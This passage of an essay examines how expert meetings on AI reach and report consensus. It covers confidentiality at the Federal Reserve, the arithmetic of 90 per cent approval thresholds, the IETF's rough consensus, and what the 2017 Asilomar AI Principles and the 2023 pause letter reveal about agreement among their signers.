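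Guest and colleagues are less sure about hiding the attendance list. Hiding it lowers the political risk of coming and prevents one controversial participant from damaging the others' reputations. Publishing it gives participants credit for working on safety, which may attract more of them and increase their influence. As a compromise, they suggest that organisers name the people who benefit from publicity, leave out the rest and say openly that the list is incomplete. They don't think it possible or desirable to hide anyone's attendance from governments. Secrecy from the public can still matter to officials. During the Cold War, the Johnson administration feared political attacks and kept its distance from the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides discussed arms control.

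Finally, they suggest that organisers consider publishing a readout, a public summary of the meeting. A readout could show that experts in both countries worry about the same risks, so that neither side neglects safety because it believes the other will do nothing. It could also list questions on which participants remain uncertain or disagree, which organisers of consensus texts rarely have much incentive to do. But a readout from unnamed people attracts less attention. If only some participants are named, readers may also take them as representative even if the doubters stayed anonymous, a problem the advice doesn't discuss.

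The evidence behind these recommendations is modest. Guest and colleagues drew on a few historical meetings, handbooks by mediators of violent conflicts, and their own experience of AI governance, though they say they had little experience with safety dialogues. None of these sources measures whether people speak more openly in private.

### The Federal Reserve's unexpected loss of privacy

The best measurements of confidentiality's effects come from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates for the United States and lost its privacy by accident. It has 19 members, made up of 7 governors in Washington and 12 presidents of regional banks. All 19 take part in the discussion, but only 12 vote at any one time.

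Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the committee's chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts had survived in the archives. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members assumed it would do the same with new ones. Greenspan had warned Congress that under such conditions the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

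The transcripts let researchers compare what the same people said before and after they began to expect an audience. Because the members neither planned nor expected the change, economists treat it as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that works somewhat like a deliberate test.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) used the Federal Reserve's 1993 decision to publish transcripts of its rate-setting meetings to test a theory about members with "career concerns", who care what outsiders will think of their competence. They coded from the transcripts whether members voiced disagreement with the chair's proposals. Their 2004 working paper reported that members did so less often after 1993, both about the interest rate and about the "bias", the committee's signal of where rates might go next. Their VoxEU column adds that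 off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions were frequent before 1993 and that prepared statements became more common afterwards.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, studied the same event with computer analysis of the text. They covered the four years before the change and the four years after it, and followed the 19 people who were members when it happened. They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members reported on the economy from notes prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded.

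After the change, members gave longer speeches in the policy discussion and talked to each other less. The average member spoke 30 per cent more words and cited 45 per cent more numbers, but made 16 per cent fewer separate statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions.

These averages could have other causes. The economy changed during those years, and after 1993 staff began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. A recession or a new editing policy should affect both groups about equally, but publicity should affect newcomers more because they have more of a reputation to build.

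| Change after 1993 for a newer member, relative to a colleague with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve | As a share of the average before the change |
|---|---|
| Numbers cited when reporting on the economy | +48% |
| Numbers cited in the policy discussion | +78% |
| Statements in the policy discussion | −34% |
| Questions in the policy discussion | −52% |

Newer members also raised a wider range of topics when reporting on the economy and a narrower range when discussing policy. This is consistent with them preparing harder for the economic reports and taking fewer risks in the policy discussion, which they couldn't prepare for.

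The evidence for a loss of dissent is weaker than the evidence for a loss of back-and-forth discussion. Hansen and colleagues used the topics each member discussed to estimate how likely that member was to be disagreeing with Greenspan. By this measure, newer members became about 3.5 per cent more likely than veterans to go along with him, but the estimate for members as a whole hardly changed. When the researchers used directly coded disagreements instead, the gap between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Meade and Stasavage found a drop in dissent, but their before-and-after comparison is less able to rule out other causes.

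But after 1993, the topics that newer members raised also had more influence on what their colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, went on to discuss. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as important as the harm from conformity. Their measure shows whose topics spread through the committee, but not whether the committee set better interest rates.

Members may also have moved some of their disagreements into private conversations. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan would visit the governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues doubt that such visits explain their results, because the results became stronger when they looked only at the regional presidents, who worked in other cities. Recording a drafting session is still likely to move some of the bargaining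 outside the room.

### Disagreement that never reaches the vote

Even when discussion is private, votes may not reflect what people think. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared what members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee said about Chairman Greenspan's proposals between 1989 and 1997 with how they voted. In her corrected figures, voting members voiced disagreement with his interest-rate proposal 11.8 per cent of the time, and non-voting members did so 19.3 per cent of the time. Only 7.5 per cent of official votes were dissents, even though those votes also covered the bias (the committee's leaning on future rate changes), which drew more disagreement than the rate did.

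Meade suggests several reasons why a member might argue against a proposal and then vote for it. The disagreement may be small, or the member may think that frequent dissents weaken the institution. The member may also want to support the chair, who has to defend the decision before Congress. Arguing can also influence the next decision, even if the member gives way on this one. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), a summary of more recent research, calls this pattern "disagreement without dissent" and attributes it to the committee's internal dynamics, including the chair's power.

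The same pattern appears outside central banks. Meade cites a study of the United States Supreme Court in the late nineteenth century in which justices dissented in 40 per cent of private conference votes but only 9 per cent of official decisions. The justices had already voted against the majority in front of each other, so many of them were avoiding public dissent. An AI convening that takes a private vote and then asks for a public endorsement should expect a similar gap, and the private vote will usually better reflect what people believe.

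### From central bankers to AI experts

Publicity might suppress more dissent at an AI meeting than it did at the Federal Reserve, especially among junior people, because AI researchers may have more to lose than central bankers. FOMC members worried about people reading their remarks five years later, and governors serve terms of up to 14 years. A company employee who criticises her employer's plans at a conference could face consequences within days if someone attributes the remark to her.

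The benefit of publicity is probably also smaller. FOMC members have staff, briefing books and weeks between meetings to prepare. Someone who flies in for a weekend to edit twenty principles has less opportunity to prepare, though publishing names beside written comments might make people read the draft more carefully.

Hansen and colleagues point out, however, that in some theories, experts who are confident of their ability exaggerate their differences from the group in public to look clever. Several famous AI scientists owe their public reputations partly to disagreeing with other famous scientists. Recording a meeting might make them more combative and junior participants more timid, so its effect on total dissent is hard to predict.

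Confidentiality also protects participants less from governments than from the press. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than American participants do, which may limit what they can say. A promise not to quote anyone does little for a scientist who must report to a ministry when she gets home, or who suspects that another participant will. A secret ballot would help her more, if she trusts the people who count the votes.

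### Checking a consensus reached in private

The main objection to this privacy is that outsiders have to take the organisers' word for the result. If nobody may say who objected, a chair can describe a divided meeting as a broad consensus, and participants can't easily prove otherwise. Private drafting also looks bad. Paul Berg thought inviting journalists to Asilomar in 1975 had protected the conference from seeming like "a secretive meeting". Guest and colleagues, who report his view, suspect avoiding this impression usually matters less than frank discussion, but they recommend his approach for a meeting that needs wide public legitimacy.

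Schonhardt-Bailey's *Warsh Review* explains that Kevin Warsh, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, tried to balance demands for transparency against the need for genuine deliberation when he reviewed the Bank of England's practices. He recommended that the Bank promptly publish each decision with a summary of the reasons and each member's vote, according to the World Economic Forum's *How can we improve central bank transparency?* (2015). Named votes suit officials who exercise public power, but they would expose company employees and scientists under political pressure to the risk that confidentiality was supposed to remove.

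Such groups could publish anonymous totals instead. For each item, including those that failed, the organisers would report how many people attended, voted yes, voted no, abstained or didn't answer. The Chatham House Rule allows this, since totals don't reveal how any individual voted unless the vote is unanimous or nearly so. A participant willing to be named can still make their concern public by signing a statement afterwards.

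Publishing vote totals addresses only part of the objection, because totals can hide a split between sectors. Suppose 36 of 40 participants approve a restriction on AI companies and four reject it. If those four are the only company employees present, the result means something very different than if they came from different sectors. The organisers could publish separate totals for each sector, but "companies: 0 yes, 4 no" would reveal four votes that they promised to keep secret. They could ask the four whether they mind, merge small groups into larger ones, or give the full breakdown to an outside auditor who confirms the published description. In a group of eight, even a single no vote may lead people to guess who cast it.

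## Approval thresholds: what 90 per cent support does and does not show

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2017 Asilomar conference, reported that at least 90 per cent of participants supported each of the 23 published principles in the final survey, but it did not give totals. The technology site Gizmodo, which quoted two attendees soon afterwards, reported that the discussions had often been contentious and that the organisers chose the 90 per cent figure "to set a high bar".

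Ninety per cent support was a demanding threshold for such a mixed group. The guests included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, and Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook and a long-standing sceptic of such warnings. If nearly everyone answered the survey, no large faction can have opposed any principle on the list. The survey result is therefore firmer evidence of agreement than a round of comments without a vote.

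### What the Institute left out

Neither the Institute's account of the process nor Conn's account of the conference gives the level of support for each principle, the versions that failed, the number of people who answered or the answers they could choose from. Readers therefore can't tell which principles everyone backed and which barely passed, or whether the attendees rejected anything important.

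The response rate is missing, and it could greatly change how much support the 90 per cent threshold represents. Conn names about 157 people, including the organisers. If they all voted, a principle needed 142 votes. If only 100 voted and the Institute based its percentages on them, 90 votes were enough, which is 57 per cent of the people on Conn's list. The Institute's phrase "of the conference participants" suggests that it meant 90 per cent of everyone who took part, but people often write "participants" when they mean those who replied.

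The level of support also depends on whether people with no opinion are counted. In one survey item reproduced in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, 42 per cent of an expert panel strongly agreed, 42 per cent agreed, 8 per cent had no opinion and 8 per cent disagreed. Support was 84 per cent, below the 90 per cent required at Asilomar. If an organiser leaves out the people with no opinion, support rises to 91 per cent and the item passes. In the next round everyone who answered agreed, but the percentages alone don't show whether those who hadn't agreed before changed their minds or stopped replying.

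Other people who survey AI experts have published these details. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), researchers sent 50 statements about what AI companies should do to 92 experts, and 51 responded. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's summary, *New Survey*, respondents could choose one of five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or "I don't know". The researchers published the percentage who chose each answer for every statement. The 55 per cent response rate is a weakness, but readers know about it and can apply any threshold they like to the results.

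A yes can also hide reservations. The philosopher Patrick Lin, who signed the Asilomar list, told Conn that he agreed "in general" with the principle that efforts to reduce AI risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact", but he had trouble with the word "commensurate". If planners multiply the size of a catastrophe by its probability, he said, an enormous but extremely unlikely disaster can outweigh everything else, so it matters whether they look at the probability, the damage or the product of the two.

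### The arithmetic of a hundred voters

Suppose 100 people vote yes or no on 23 items, and an item needs 90 yes votes. Any eleven people can block an item by voting no. This threshold gives small groups a lot of power over what gets into the text, but it guarantees little about how many people support the text as a whole.

If two items both passed, at most ten of the 100 voters rejected each one, so at most 20 rejected either and at least 80 accepted both. With three items the guaranteed minimum falls to 70, and it falls by another ten with each further item. In general, if at most *r* of the 100 voters reject each item, at least 100 − *kr* of them accept all of any *k* items. At 90 per cent approval, the guaranteed minimum is ten people for nine items and zero for ten.

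If 100 people vote on a list of 23 items and each item needs 90 per cent support, every item can pass even though no voter accepts the whole list. Each item can draw up to 10 rejections and still pass, so the list can draw 230, or 2.3 per voter. For example, voters 1 to 10 could reject the first item, voters 11 to 20 the second, and so on, starting again at voter 1 after the tenth and twentieth items. Thirty voters would then reject three items each and the other 70 would reject two each, while every item would have exactly 90 per cent support.

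If each item in a statement gets 90 per cent support from 100 people, the same ten people may have rejected every item, or different people may have rejected different items. If the organiser reports only that every item passed, readers cannot tell which happened.

The share of Asilomar voters who accepted all 23 principles was probably somewhere between those two extremes. If each voter had an independent 10 per cent chance of rejecting each principle, about nine in 100 would accept them all. But objections tend to cluster, because someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy may well reject several principles about it, and clustering leaves more people who accept the whole list. Many principles may also have won far more than 90 per cent support. If average support was 97 per cent, there were at most 69 rejections for every 100 voters, so at least 31 of them accepted every principle.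 If average support was below about 95.7 per cent, it is possible that no one did.

If the organisers kept each person's answers together, they could have reported the share of attendees who accepted all 23 principles instead of leaving readers to guess it. That share can't be worked out from the signatures the Institute collected. Gizmodo counted nearly 2,300 endorsements, including 880 from AI and robotics researchers, so the great majority came from people who hadn't been at the conference.

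### Can the accepted items contradict each other?

When a group votes on claims one at a time, it can approve a set of claims that cannot all be true, even if each member's own views are consistent. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, give the example of a government with three ministers who vote on whether country X has weapons of mass destruction, whether to take some action against it, and whether that action is right if and only if X has the weapons.

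| | X has the weapons | Act if and only if X has the weapons | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Minister 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each minister's answers are consistent, but the results of the majority votes contradict one another. Different majorities hold that the government should act only if X has the weapons, that X does not have them, and that the government should act.

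A higher threshold makes it harder for a group to accept claims that contradict each other. Dietrich and List study quota rules, such as the 90 per cent rule, under which a group accepts a claim when at least a fixed number of members accept it. Suppose a group of 100 people, each with consistent views, uses the 90 per cent rule and accepts a set of claims that cannot all be true. Each person must have rejected at least one of the claims, which makes at least 100 rejections. An accepted claim can have at most ten rejections, so the set must contain at least ten claims.

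Dietrich and List prove the general version. They call a set of claims minimally inconsistent if the claims cannot all be true together but removing any one of them would make the rest consistent. Let *n* be the number of voters, *m* the quota and *z* the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set among the claims up for a vote. The accepted claims are guaranteed to be consistent exactly when *m* > *n* − *n*/*z*. With 100 voters and a quota of 90, this holds when *z* is at most nine.

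| Yes votes needed out of 100 | Voters who can block an item | Fewest voters who accept both of any two accepted items | Fewest items in a contradictory accepted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 2 | 3 |
| 75 | 26 | 50 | 4 |
| 90 | 11 | 80 | 10 |
| 95 | 6 | 90 | 20 |

Any tight budget can produce a ten-way contradiction. Suppose a fund can pay for only nine of ten candidate research programmes, and all 100 voters know this. Ten voters would drop the first programme, another ten would drop the second, and so on, so each voter has an affordable plan. Every programme wins 90 per cent support, and the meeting therefore recommends all ten, one more than the fund can pay for.

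Any nine of the 23 Asilomar principles must therefore be consistent with one another, if the attendees had consistent views and read the words in the same way. They may have read them differently. When Gizmodo remarked that the call for "beneficial intelligence" was vague, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, one of the local organisers, said, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." If attendees interpreted a principle differently, they were in effect voting on different claims, and the theorem no longer applies.

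### Conclusions that fail although their premises pass

Consistency is a minimal requirement for a text. Readers also draw conclusions from the text, and a 90 per cent approval threshold doesn't ensure that the group accepts those conclusions. Three invented claims illustrate this.

- Nobody can yet reliably test whether an advanced AI system is deceiving its developers.
- If nobody can reliably test this, companies should not let such systems run power grids.
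- Companies should not let such systems run power grids.

Ten of 100 voters think that reliable tests exist, so they reject the opening claim and see no need for the ban. Another ten agree that there are no such tests but think that human supervision of the grid is enough, so they reject the conditional claim and the ban. The remaining 80 accept all three. Both claims pass with 90 votes each, and the ban fails with 80.

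The published text would contain the two premises without the conclusion. A journalist who combined the premises would follow the logic and report that the experts want AI kept away from power grids, even though they had voted on that proposal and rejected it. Dietrich and List show that any uniform quota short of unanimity can produce such gaps once the agenda contains three or more claims that contradict one another only when all are taken together. The two premises and the denial of the ban form such a set.

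A chair could close the gap by treating earlier decisions as binding. Once the group had passed the premises, the ban would follow without a vote. But if the chair put the ban to a vote first, the ban would fail. Dietrich and List call such a procedure path-dependent and point out that whoever sets the order can exploit it. A drafting group that works through a text line by line and refuses to reopen settled lines is using such a procedure.

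A proposal's absence from the Asilomar list doesn't show that the attendees disliked it. Under a 90 per cent threshold, a claim with 89 per cent support is left out, as is one with 5 per cent. A claim and its opposite can both fail, and they will whenever the group is at all evenly divided.

### Why weaker sentences win more votes

Weakening a claim can gain supporters but not lose them, as long as people are consistent. An approval threshold therefore favours weaker claims, even if nobody sets out to weaken the text.

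For example, a breakout group might send two versions of a principle to the final vote. The strong version is "Developers should let independent experts test every advanced model, and should not release a model that fails." The weak version leaves out the second half, about release. Seventy of 100 people accept the strong version and 93 accept the weak one, so only the weak version meets a 90 per cent threshold and goes on the list. At least 23 people accepted testing but not a ban on releasing models that fail.

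The two results together would be more informative than the weak sentence alone. They would show near-unanimity on testing, a clear majority for making the test results binding, and how many people support testing but not binding results. The Asilomar organisers must have had similar data for the principles that existed in several versions, since they surveyed people on each version.

Drafters can also weaken a text by joining rival proposals with "or". If 50 people in a group of 100 want governments to license AI developers and a different 45 want the industry to police itself, neither proposal reaches 90 per cent. "Governments or the industry should ensure that developers behave responsibly" can win all 95, even though none of them has changed position. It excludes only people who want no oversight.

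Weaker claims have this advantage only if people vote purely on whether they believe them, but voters also care about what a sentence suggests. "Governments should regulate the most dangerous military uses of AI" follows from "Governments should regulate all military uses of AI". A campaigner who believes the latter may still vote against the former, because readers could take it to mean that the other uses are fine. Dan Weld complained about the principle on capability caution for a similar reason. If enough people vote this way, the weaker sentence can get less support than the stronger one.

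Tactical voting may also work against the weaker version. According to Dietrich and List, voters under a quota rule can't gain by misreporting their views if they only want the group's verdict on each item to match their own. Someone who thinks a claim is true can only make it less likely to pass by voting no. But the incentives change if the organisers will publish only one of several competing versions of a principle.

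Suppose 100 people vote and the organisers publish whichever version has most support. If 91 accept the strong version and 95 accept the weak one, both pass and the weak one goes on the list. But if six people who accept both vote against the weak version, its support falls to 89, below the threshold, and the strong one goes on the list instead. The Institute doesn't explain how it chose when two versions of a principle both reached 90 per cent. Publishing the strongest version that passes would be a better rule, because it would remove this reason for tactical voting and make the text as informative as the threshold allows.

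### Thresholds in Delphi studies and at a later Asilomar meeting

Ninety per cent is a stricter threshold than Delphi researchers typically set. Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) reviewed a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Ninety-eight claimed to assess consensus, but 72 defined it, and 64 did so in advance. The most common definition was a percentage of agreement. The 25 studies that used it set a median threshold of 75 per cent.

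With a 75 per cent threshold, four items can all pass even if nobody accepts all four, because a different quarter of the group may reject each one. *Sample records for modified delphi consensus* includes a summary of a Chinese panel on the treatment of trapped nerves in the neck. The panel consulted 30 experts over three rounds and counted 70 per cent agreement as consensus, so up to nine of the 30 could disagree with a recommendation that passed.

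How much agreement a threshold shows depends on the statement being voted on, so Asilomar's higher threshold does not mean that its attendees agreed more than these doctors did. Medical panels often vote on whether to give a particular treatment to a particular kind of patient, and a doctor who disagrees can say what she would do instead. One Asilomar principle is that AI systems should be safe. "Who can object to the safety one?" Lin asked in his interview. Getting 75 per cent for a specific treatment may take more shared belief than getting 90 per cent for that principle.

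The missing definitions in Diamond and colleagues' sample are a more serious problem than the low thresholds. An organiser who sees the results before choosing a cut-off can set it at the top of a gap in the scores. If 23 items score between 90 and 99 per cent and the next highest scores 81, then "at least 90 per cent" and "at least 82 per cent" produce the same list, but the first sounds more impressive. Neither the Institute nor Gizmodo says when the organisers chose 90. They may well have chosen it in advance, but announcing it before the vote would have removed the doubt.

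Some organisers set no approval threshold. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at the same conference grounds in Asilomar to discuss AI in connection with nuclear and biological weapons. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) presents seven principles that the conference's secretariat adopted "on the basis of deliberations" among those experts, and it mentions no vote.

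The secretariat is candid in presenting the principles as its own and saying only that it drew on the experts' discussions. This also meant that the drafters didn't need 90 per cent of the experts to agree, and some of the text is fairly strong. One principle is that AI systems must not initiate or authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that any AI system involved in decisions about them must be open to audit by both civilian and military authorities. Readers learn what the secretariat thinks after listening to the experts, but not how many of the experts would have voted for the audits.

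### Rough consensus: answering objections instead of counting heads

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards that computers use to communicate online, has long refused to settle such questions by counting votes. One of its mottos, from a 1992 talk by Dave Clark, begins "We reject: kings, presidents and voting." Its working groups instead look for "rough consensus", which Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains as a state in which the group has properly considered every objection, even if it hasn't satisfied every objector.

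An older IETF guideline stated that 51 per cent of a working group was not rough consensus and that 99 per cent was better than rough. Resnick argues that no percentage can settle whether a group has reached rough consensus. A count may give a good guess, he writes, but it can hide an important minority view.

Resnick gives the example of a group of more than 100 people who broadly support a new protocol, a set of rules for exchanging data. A few members point out that it will congest the network because it can't slow down when traffic builds up. Nobody replies to them. The chair asks for final comments, and 100 people write that the document is ready. On Resnick's account there is not even rough consensus, because the objection is still open, although the protocol would have passed easily under the Asilomar rule.

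Resnick thinks a chair may also declare rough consensus for an option with about five people in favour and a hundred against. In his example, half a dozen experts do all the work in a group, and all but one of them want to keep a well-tested algorithm. The other prefers a more elegant one that suits his company's hardware. After the experts explain why a new algorithm isn't worth the risk, he recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part, to write in support of his choice. The chair asks each of them whether they have any new information and receives no answer.

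Adding supporters to the group polled can raise any approval percentage, including one from an invited conference. A principle with 85 supporters among 100 guests falls short of a 90 per cent threshold. If the organisers invite 50 more people who all support it, it passes with 135 out of 150, although none of the original 15 doubters has changed their mind or received an answer. The percentage describes only the people who came, and even organisers who aren't trying to rig the result tend to invite people who find the subject important.

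The IETF's chairs also ask a different question, "Can anyone not live with choice A?", and then request reasons. Resnick prefers this to "Is everyone OK with choice A?", which invites people to mention every small dislike. Some objectors will find that they merely dislike the choice, while others may convince the group that it won't work. He adds that an absence of objections isn't enough, because a proposal that meets with complete apathy has no useful consensus behind it. That would count against some very weak sentences that pass a vote easily.

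Sometimes the chair asks people to hum for or against a proposal, to gauge support without a count. The hum is supposed to show where to start the discussion, but Resnick complains that chairs increasingly treat it as an anonymous vote and declare the loudest side the winner. He warns that the wording and order of the questions can strongly affect the humming, and that a show of overwhelming support may discourage someone from raising an essential concern.

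He also describes two ways a group can appear to agree while the problems remain. In capitulation, tired objectors tell the others to do what they want. In horse-trading, two sides drop their objections to each other's proposals and include both. A 90 per cent threshold easily allows horse-trading. If eleven people dislike one principle and a different eleven dislike another, each group can block something the other wants, so both have a reason to make a deal. Both principles can then pass with 100 per cent support, even though 22 people voted for something they believe is wrong.

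Readers would have learned more about the Asilomar vote from Resnick's approach than they do from the percentage. Someone would have had to ask the few people who rejected each principle for their reasons and reply to them. This could also have saved a principle that failed only because eleven people misunderstood it.

Resnick bases his claim that voting leads to worse technical results on the IETF's experience, and he offers no measurements. He also admits that many of the IETF's current practices don't follow the principles he describes. Those principles suit engineering, where a group can often find out whether a protocol will congest a network by building and testing it. A group can't test the claim that AI should benefit as many people as possible in that way. When the objection is about values, "we have considered your point and disagree" may be the only answer available, and the person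 who decides whether it is good enough has a great deal of power.

In the IETF, that person is the chair, who is supposed to know the technical work well enough to judge and must give the objector reasons for the decision. An objector who thinks the chair got it wrong can appeal. At a weekend conference on AI, the chair may also be the organiser, who wants to announce an agreed text soon afterwards. An attendee who thinks the chair dismissed her objection may have nobody to appeal to.

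## What the 23 Asilomar principles committed their supporters to

The organisers of the 2017 Asilomar conference wanted to find out what vision for AI the field shared, "should it exist", as the Future of Life Institute put it. In the vote, nearly all the participants approved 23 principles. How much of a shared vision this shows depends on what people would have to do or give up to follow them.

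The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) committed its supporters to little that anyone could check. Of the 23 principles, 19 use "should" and three use "must". The remaining one describes the designers and builders of advanced AI as "stakeholders in the moral implications" of their work, with a responsibility to shape those implications. Most of the principles don't specify who has to act, and none sets a number or a deadline.

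### What the principles rule out

The principle "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided" rules out only the view that such a race is desirable or worth accepting, which few people would defend in public. Though it sounds firm, a campaigner for a treaty banning these weapons can support it, and so can a general who wants his country to build them first so that its rivals give up competing. The general would not have supported "No state should build weapons that select and attack targets without human approval."

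Two researchers who signed the principles gave the Institute different reasons for supporting this one. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales worried that armies would field "stupid AI" that can't distinguish combatants from civilians, and that despots and terrorists would use it. Stefano Ermon of Stanford didn't want his work to help anyone develop weapons or start wars. A weapon that reliably distinguished soldiers from civilians would resolve only the first of these concerns.

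Under the value alignment principle, highly autonomous systems should have goals and behaviour that "can be assured to align with human values". How much this commits supporters to depends on what "assured" means. Hardly anyone would object if designers only had to take reasonable care, but many companies would object if designers had to prove that a system was aligned, because they could not release one that had merely done well in tests. Francesca Rossi of IBM called this principle the one closest to her heart and signed it, although she wanted a stronger version that also covered systems working closely with a human decision-maker.

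The principle on judicial transparency is a stronger commitment because it rules out something that a serious party might want. It requires any autonomous system involved in a court's decisions to provide "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority". Suppose a program predicts more accurately than judges which defendants will reoffend, but nobody can explain its individual predictions. A reformer who cares most about accuracy would want judges to use it, and the principle rules that out, though people can argue over what counts as satisfactory in other cases.

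The "Capability Caution" principle states that, "there being no consensus", people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Read literally, this excludes the serious view that AI will certainly never match human intelligence, though someone who holds that view can reply that it is a conclusion from evidence, not an assumption. The principle doesn't warn against strong assumptions that AI will become superhuman, or that it will do so soon.

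That one-sidedness probably explains why Dan Weld agreed with the principle but disliked its apparent implication that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He opposed all unjustified assumptions, and this sentence addressed only one kind. He was much more worried about job loss, and the resulting need for guaranteed health care, education and a basic income, than about "Skynet", the killer computer in the *Terminator* films. He also thought a terrorist was more likely to program an AI system to kill Americans than the system was to decide to do so on its own.

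The drafters could have met Weld's objection by warning against strong assumptions in either direction. Roman Yampolskiy might then have objected, because he wants researchers to assume AI will become maximally capable, much as cryptographers prepare for the worst case. He could still have accepted the change on the grounds that preparing for something is different from predicting it.

### The 2023 pause letter as a follow-up test

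In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter cited the Asilomar principle that advanced AI should be managed with "commensurate care and resources" and said this was not happening. It therefore gave supporters of that principle a specific case in which to decide what the principle required.

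Supporters of the Asilomar principles split over the 2023 pause letter. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind among those who signed the principles. Musk also signed the pause letter, as Kahn reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023), and so did Bengio. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio explained that he wanted to alert the public to the need to slow down, because development was accelerating at the expense of precaution and ethics and governments needed time to develop national and international rules. Stuart Russell, who had helped organise the Asilomar conference, also supported the letter, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

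The Institute cited the Asilomar principles in asking for a pause, which Kurzweil rejected. In *Statement from Ray Kurzweil, Inventor, Best-Selling Author and Futurist*, he called the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague to be practical. He added that anyone who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that didn't, and that a pause would delay benefits in medicine, education and renewable energy. He thought there were more tailored ways to address the signers' safety concerns. He also mentioned that he had been actively involved in creating the Asilomar guidelines.

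Hassabis didn't sign either, according to *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023). Meyer doesn't say why, and a missing signature is weaker evidence of disagreement than a refusal to sign. Two months later, Hassabis signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk.

Other Asilomar attendees also didn't sign the pause letter, though attending the conference doesn't show which principles they supported. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it was a step in the right direction but refused to sign because six months was far too short, according to *On the FLI Open Letter*. Yann LeCun had agreed to the principles despite his scepticism about existential risk, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. His name also appeared on the pause letter,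 but a commenter on *FLI open letter* reported that he hadn't signed it.

A supporter of the principle could reject the letter because she thought that the labs were already careful enough, that a pause wouldn't make them more careful, or that it would do too little. Kurzweil objected to the remedy but accepted that the signers' concerns needed addressing, and Yudkowsky wanted a much stronger remedy. Neither argued that the labs were taking enough care. The principle therefore failed the follow-up test on whether to pause, but its supporters may have agreed more closely on whether the labs' care was "commensurate", the question closest to its wording. Because the letter combined the two questions, the signatures can't be used to measure agreement on each one separately.

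### Had six years changed their views?

Perhaps the supporters of the principle agreed about its implications in 2017 and came to disagree later. Language models improved greatly in the six years between the conference and the letter, and some people changed their minds. Bengio wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that an unexpected acceleration had changed his opinion. He and Kurzweil might well have given the same answer in 2017, or even in early 2022.

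Bengio could also change his mind about a pause without giving up the principle. "Commensurate" care means care in proportion to what is at stake, so someone who comes to see AI as more dangerous should want more care. That flexibility is reasonable in a rule meant to last for decades, but it means that the level of care depends mostly on each supporter's own estimate of the danger, and supporters of the 2017 text did not have to agree on one.

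Changing circumstances explain Kurzweil's refusal less well. A pause in 2017 would also have slowed medical progress and given an advantage to rivals who ignored it. In the spring of 2023, he and Bengio were responding to the same proposal and broadly the same public evidence. If they had agreed in 2017 on how to weigh the benefits of AI against its risks, one of them must have changed his view considerably since. The organisers could have tested for such agreement at the conference by describing a future system and asking whether its developer should stop. They mention no such question in their account of the process.

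Weld's and Yampolskiy's comments are better evidence that supporters agreed only on the wording of the principles. The two read Capability Caution very differently, and the passage of time can't explain why, because the Institute's page with their comments is dated 18 January 2017, ten days after the conference ended.

### What critics found missing

Bill Hibbard, who writes about AI safety and ethics, published his objections within a month of the conference. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) argued that the two transparency principles were much too narrow, because one applies when a system has caused harm and the other covers court decisions. Hibbard wanted developers to publicly disclose what every advanced system is for and how it works, because its effects on people's lives may be too subtle for them to notice. For example,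 an AI companion might gradually shift its users' political opinions without doing anything they would recognise as harm.

Hibbard also applied something like the exclusion test to the principles on sharing AI's benefits and prosperity. He pointed out that these could mean subsistence payments for people who lose their jobs and enormous wealth for the owners of AI systems. That reading is ungenerous, since the text calls for prosperity to be "shared broadly". But the principle sets no minimum share, so an owner could claim that such an arrangement complies with it.

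He refused to sign because he thought signing would indicate that he accepted the lack of a transparency principle. He had attended the Institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico but was not invited to Asilomar, where he wrote that he or either of two like-minded colleagues could have argued for a strong transparency principle. Such a principle might still have failed, because many attendees worked for companies with trade secrets and just over a tenth of the voters could block any principle.

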